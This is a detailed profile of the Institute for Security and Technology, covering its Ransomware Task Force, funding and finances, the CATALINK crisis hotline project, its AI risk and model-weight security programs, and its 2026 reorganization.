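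IST may use Oakland mainly as a mailing address. For 2020 it listed no rent and only $8,498 in total office expenses. In 2023 it had 21 employees and again listed no rent, and its address was a post office box, according to Siviq. Unless a donor lent it space, most of the staff probably worked from home or elsewhere.

IST has nevertheless emphasized its Bay Area location. In its 2021 brochure, it argued that the US government had once driven new technology but that companies now did. It said that policymakers were no longer involved when companies released new products, and that the companies did not always understand the security risks. An institute with contacts in Silicon Valley and in national capitals, it argued, could bring the two together. In September 2026, Reiner called IST "one of very few policy think tanks" in the Bay Area and said this left it "uniquely positioned" to deal with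 threats from new technology. "Uniquely" goes too far, because the Hoover Institution and Livermore's Center for Global Security Research are in the same region, and the group had held some of its most important early meetings with their help.

The other half of the argument depends on access to government. In 2020, IST still described itself as a West Coast institute with collaborators in Washington. It issued its September 2026 announcement from both Oakland and Washington, but did not say when it had set up in the capital or how many of its staff worked there.

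## How the programs grew, 2020 to 2026

Nine months after changing its name, IST published the ransomware report that made its reputation in Washington. Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. Many gangs also steal the files and threaten to publish them.

### The Ransomware Task Force

IST launched its Ransomware Task Force in early 2021, according to the Hewlett Foundation, and recruited more than 60 experts from industry, government, law enforcement, civil society and international organizations. Their report, *Combating Ransomware*, came out on April 29, 2021 (Institute for Security and Technology, 2022). *Combating Ransomware* runs to 81 pages (Security Magazine, *New ransomware task force seeks to disrupt ransom payments*, 2021) and makes 48 recommendations to deter attacks, make them less profitable, help organizations prepare, and improve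 how they respond.

Within weeks of the report's release, an attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel supplier. Others hit the meat producer JBS and the software company Kaseya. The Kaseya attack knocked out services for nearly 1,500 organizations, according to CyberScoop's *A year after report, task force urges U.S. to keep ransomware* (2022). The report's proposals were ready for officials who suddenly needed a ransomware policy.

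IST has kept its own count of how many recommendations governments and companies have acted on. Its labels changed along the way ("tangible" progress became "significant"), but the counts are roughly comparable:

| | Tangible or significant progress | Some action | No known action |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 12 | 29 | 7 |
| December 2022 | 18 | 25 | 5 |
| May 2023 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| April 2024 | 24 | 20 | 4 |

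In December 2022, 43 of the 48 recommendations had seen some implementation. For 2023 and 2024, IST gave the total as 92 percent, which works out to 44. That was only one more than in 2022, but six more recommendations had moved into the top category.

"Some action" is also a low bar, because the 92 percent includes 20 of the 24 recommendations outside the top category. IST held an event on those 24 in April 2024, and its *24 in ’24* (2024) describes them as having seen "little to no progress". IST's five-year review, *The Ransomware Task Force at 5 Years* (2026), is subtitled "Progress… and Backsliding".

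Nobody outside IST appears to have audited the count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Annual Report 2023* quotes praise from the Washington Post's editorial board and from Politico, but both repeated IST's own figure of 92 percent. Journalists who looked at ransomware itself were less impressed. IT World Canada's *Ransomware Task Force report two years later* (2023) found "mixed signs of success." Fewer victims may have been paying, but the average payment had risen 58 percent in one quarter, to $408,644. That spring CyberScoop reported that the task force was worried about how little data existed on attacks and attackers.

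Ransomware attacks kept increasing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *2024 Annual Report* cites a 73 percent rise in one year, based on the task force's incident map. *The Ransomware Task Force report five years later* says reported incidents rose from about 3,000 in 2022 to 8,000 in 2025, although fewer than 30 percent of US victims chose to pay. Attacks might have grown faster without the task force's advice, but there is little evidence for IST's claim in September 2026 that the task force had enabled governments to "reduce the harm of ransomware and downgrade the threat".

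The task force's influence is easier to see in particular cases, such as its call for a standard format for reporting attacks. In November 2022, IST, the Cyber Threat Alliance and eight other organizations proposed a format to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which had asked for ideas on a new reporting requirement. Progress since then has been slow. IST's progress chart of April 2026 cites a government notice from that February about town hall meetings on the reporting rule.

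The task force also wrote a guide for small and medium-sized businesses, with 40 safeguards chosen because they were effective and easy to put in place. IST later compared the guide with claims data from one cyber insurance company, Resilience, and judged that the safeguards, if applied properly, could have prevented at least 68 percent of the attacks.

### The money that followed

The Hewlett Foundation awarded IST $375,000 on November 2, 2021, to help carry out the task force's plan. In 2022 it gave another $1 million, which IST described as support for the task force. Grant data list the purpose more broadly as "the cyber program", so some of the money may have gone to other cybersecurity work. Craig Newmark Philanthropies pledged $2 million through 2024 for work on ransomware and information security policy.

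Newmark later gave much more. His foundation gave $3.7 million between 2022 and 2024, and Hewlett gave $2.8 million between 2020 and 2023, according to Grantable, a company that compiles grants from tax filings. Together they supplied 73 percent of the $8.9 million in grants Grantable found for 2020 to 2024. That total leaves out much of what companies and governments gave, but IST depended on the two foundations during its fastest growth. Hewlett closed its cybersecurity program in 2023, so IST had to find other large donors.

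### Three thematic pillars

With more projects to manage, IST stopped organizing itself by type of work and in 2022 created three thematic pillars:

- **Future of Digital Security** covered the risks of depending on digital systems. The Ransomware Task Force was its main project, and research on the security of open-source software joined it later.
- **Geopolitics of Technology** covered technology's effects on power between and within states. It included work for the US embassy in Kyiv on Russian disinformation, and the Digital Cognition and Democracy Initiative, which studied how digital technology affects memory, attention and reasoning. The Strategic Balancing Initiative, on industrial competition between the United States and China, also belonged to it.
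- **Innovation and Catastrophic Risk** covered threats that civilization might not survive. Its projects were CATALINK and research on AI in nuclear command systems, including forecasts made with the prediction platform Metaculus.

Reiner wrote that IST created the pillars to keep up with its growing list of projects. In the program descriptions that Cause IQ reproduces, an older name follows each pillar in brackets: "internet security", "future digital threats to democracy", and "CATALINK and nuclear weapons". IST had reported its spending in 2020 under the same three lines, so the pillars mostly renamed existing subject areas.

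### CATALINK

CATALINK began while the organization was still called Technology for Global Security. At the January 2019 workshop on nuclear command, Eric Grosse, a former head of security and privacy engineering at Google, suggested using recent advances in secure hardware and encryption to build a new kind of hotline. The group and its partners developed the idea at a second workshop at Stanford on October 21 and 22, 2019. They published the design and the name in the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance*, a joint report dated May 23, 2020, about ten weeks before the relaunch. The name combines "cataclysm" and "link". IST now dates the project to 2019, the year of both workshops.

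Some pairs of nuclear-armed states have no direct line between their leaders, and no hotline connects more than two such states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's website for its CATALINK project. Existing hotlines could fail in a war that destroyed power grids and phone networks. CATALINK would add a backup with three parts. A leader would type a message on the Puck, a small, durable computer that does little except encrypt and send text. A device called the Broker would choose a route for the message. The message would then travel over ROCCS, an always-on mesh network that passes messages between relays on several radio frequencies, so losing a few relays would not cut the connection.

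The designers admitted that engineering was only part of the problem. A government may refuse to use a device that a rival could have tampered with, and may not trust one built by a private company either. They chose to make the design open source and use as few components as possible, so that each country's engineers could inspect everything. This might persuade a government that the device was safe, but a leader could still refuse to answer. In a 2025 paper for IST, Christian Steins listed refusal to respond and coercion among the ways states misuse crisis hotlines.

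In 2020, the next step for the crisis communications network was to be a prototype. In November 2024, IST was still holding a workshop on the basic design, where participants discussed whether satellites could keep the network running if ground equipment failed and advised IST to consult engineers from Russia and China. Diplomats, policy experts and technologists discussed crisis communications again at an IST workshop in Geneva on February 18, 2026. IST says the Swiss and German foreign ministries have agreed to support the project through 2027.

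### The growth of the AI programs

Until 2023, IST's work on AI was mostly about nuclear weapons. That February, it published a study with the US State Department's arms control bureau on how states could reduce the risks of AI in nuclear command. Later that year, it turned to the AI industry. With money from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, it started the AI Foundation Model Access Initiative to study what happens as developers give the public more access to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that many AI products run on.

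A working group of developers and researchers compared seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, against six kinds of risk:

- developers cutting corners in a race with one another
- malicious use
- abilities that a model has but nobody has yet noticed or used
- failure to comply with rules
- the removal of people from decisions
- the reinforcement of bias

The group concluded in December 2023 that unrestricted access to powerful models significantly increased the danger across a range of these categories.

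In 2024 the AI Risk Reduction Initiative took up the same six risks, starting with malicious use and failure to comply with rules. To reduce malicious use, it proposed safeguards for each stage of a model's life, such as screening the training data and protecting whistleblowers. It also studied how companies in other industries had failed to comply. By 2025 its working groups included more than 30 people from AI companies, government agencies and research institutions, and it ran two crisis simulations. In one, players had to respond to ambiguous signs that an AI company had lost control of a model.

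In the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report*, Reiner recalled that an exercise in the Rocky Mountains in July 2025 went badly. The industry participants expected the former officials to act decisively with powerful AI tools. The officials replied that industry had the expertise and that they found the tools unfamiliar and untrustworthy. Reiner first wondered whether IST had wasted its chance, but then took the confusion as proof that its work was needed.

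IST's main example of its influence on AI companies is Anthropic's public tracker of the company's voluntary commitments. In its annual report for 2024, IST wrote that an Anthropic representative had called the tracker "partially inspired" by IST's research. A year later, IST wrote that Anthropic had launched the tracker "inspired by IST's work", dropping the word "partially".

The SL5 Task Force had the narrower aim of stopping the most capable states from stealing AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. The research organization RAND had defined five levels of security for weights, from Level 1, which should stop amateur hackers, to Level 5, which should stop the highest-priority operations of the strongest states. RAND found that no organization had reached Level 5 and that existing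 tools could not achieve it.

IST brought together over 100 participants, including government specialists, data center operators and security engineers from leading AI companies. By the end of 2025 they had finished version 0.1 of a draft standard, with 43 controls that adapt the US government's general catalog of security measures to AI. The controls cover networks, buildings, machines, staff and supply chains. The draft concentrates on work that takes years, which companies would need to start now to have the option of Level 5 security by 2028 or 2029. IST expects the same protections to help contain AI systems that act on their own. The standard's value will depend on whether companies pay to follow it.

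Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the project. Under its old name, it also gave IST $240,597 for work on export controls for AI chips.

IST also continued its nuclear research. In April 2025, it held a workshop for AI engineers and nuclear strategists, then set up working groups whose members included a former head of US Strategic Command, which controls the American nuclear arsenal.

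### The two centers

On September 10, 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology announced its third structure in six years. Two new centers took over most of its established work.

Nicholas Leiserson leads the Center for Advancing Cybersecurity. He was previously an assistant national cyber director at the White House and worked for Congressman Jim Langevin. At IST he co-wrote a plan to reform the CVE Program, the main public catalog of software flaws, after the program nearly shut down in April 2025 over a government contract. His center builds on the Ransomware Task Force and includes a coalition of 13 education organizations that wants federal money for school cybersecurity. The center also runs UnDisruptable27, a project to protect the water systems that hospitals depend on. Newmark's foundation has supported the project since it began in 2024.

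Steven Kelly leads the Perry-Shultz Center for Technology and Strategic Stability, named after the two former secretaries who inspired the original group. He previously served in the FBI, on the National Security Council staff, and as IST's chief trust officer. The center runs CATALINK, the research on AI in nuclear command, the Strategic Balancing Initiative, and talks with Chinese experts on the risks of advanced AI.

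Artificial intelligence is a third portfolio, but it has no center and no named president. It covers AI systems that improve themselves, early signs that people are losing control of a system, and the risks of many AI agents acting together. IST did not explain why AI has no center, but one reason may be that AI is also part of its other work. The nuclear research went to Kelly, and a project on AI threats to industrial control systems went to Leiserson. The announcement does not mention the SL5 Task Force. IST had described itself as "incubating" the task force, so it may intend the group to become independent.

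Megan Stifel, who had been chief strategy officer and executive director of the Ransomware Task Force, became chief operating officer, responsible for keeping the organization's parts aligned. IST's current website lists the same three portfolios and the same leaders.

IST attributed the change to new security threats and its own growth. Like the pillars, the new structure largely formalized how IST already worked. In its annual report for 2025, IST had grouped its main projects under artificial intelligence, cyber and critical infrastructure, and nuclear. Only the Geopolitics of Technology pillar had no clear successor. Its work on China moved to Kelly's center, but the announcement did not include its research on cognition and democracy in the new structure.

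### Revenue and expenses

IST's tax returns, as published by ProPublica, show how quickly it grew:

| | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $691,948 | $538,617 | $153,331 | $500,514 |
| 2021 | $1,457,910 | $969,109 | $488,801 | $989,315 |
| 2022 | $4,408,210 | $2,667,709 | $1,740,501 | $2,917,316 |
| 2023 | $4,788,129 | $2,449,158 | $2,338,971 | $5,270,157 |
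| 2024 | $3,587,978 | $4,436,894 | −$848,916 | $4,407,372 |

IST's 2022 revenue included $1,132,738 that it received as a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and holds donations for another group. It paid out $657,738 that year, all of it to the Ukraine Defense Fund, which sends non-lethal supplies to people defending Ukraine. Cause IQ's *Ukraine Defense Fund* lists the same amount as received. IST's revenue more than doubled that year even without the sponsorship money.

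IST therefore had $475,000 in sponsorship money left at the end of 2022. It reported another $455,000 in sponsorship spending in 2024 without naming the recipient. The amounts are close, so this could be the rest of the Ukraine money, but it could equally have gone to another group.

IST's 2024 figures show a deficit partly because accounting rules excluded $1 million that it received in late December 2023 for work planned for 2024. Counting that money in 2024 instead of 2023 would raise 2024 revenue from about $3.6 million to $4.6 million and turn the deficit into a surplus of about $151,000. But spending did rise by 81 percent. Salaries below the executive level grew by about $635,000, and the sponsorship payment accounted for another $455,000.

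For 2025, IST reported revenue of $9,681,574 and expenses of $5,684,776. These figures are unaudited, and IST's annual reports do not always match its tax returns, but the increase is too large to be an accounting difference. About 96 percent of the revenue came from non-government grants, but IST does not say which programs they funded. The donors that year included Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which all fund work on AI risk, so grants for AI work probably account for part of the increase.

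### Donors and independence

IST wrote in the September 2026 announcement that its approach lets it "maintain independence and avoid government or industry biases". Its 2025 donors included the German and Swiss foreign ministries, a Canadian government program and the Organization of American States. Its corporate donors that year included Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Web Services, Mastercard, Banco Santander, the security company Zscaler and the cyber insurer Coalition.

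Government funding is the smaller concern. Foreign governments and international bodies gave IST $201,263 in 2025, about 2 percent of its revenue, and IST reported no US government grants that year. IST says the State Department was a donor in 2022 and that one of the department's bureaus helped support the Ransomware Task Force in 2024.

Companies have more at stake in what IST recommends. In February 2025, IST published proposals for how cloud providers should prevent criminals from renting their servers. The US government had proposed a rule on the subject, and IST recommended that companies work through a consortium. AWS and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, donated to IST. Executives from Microsoft and Santander sat on the steering committee of the Ransomware Task Force in 2022.

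None of this proves that donors shaped IST's advice, and at least once IST published a conclusion that a donor had reason to dislike. Meta supported IST in 2023, when Meta was the best-known American company releasing its AI models' weights for anyone to download. That December, IST warned that this kind of open access increased the risks. IST names most of its donors but not what each one gave, and some remain anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its budget comes from the companies it writes about.
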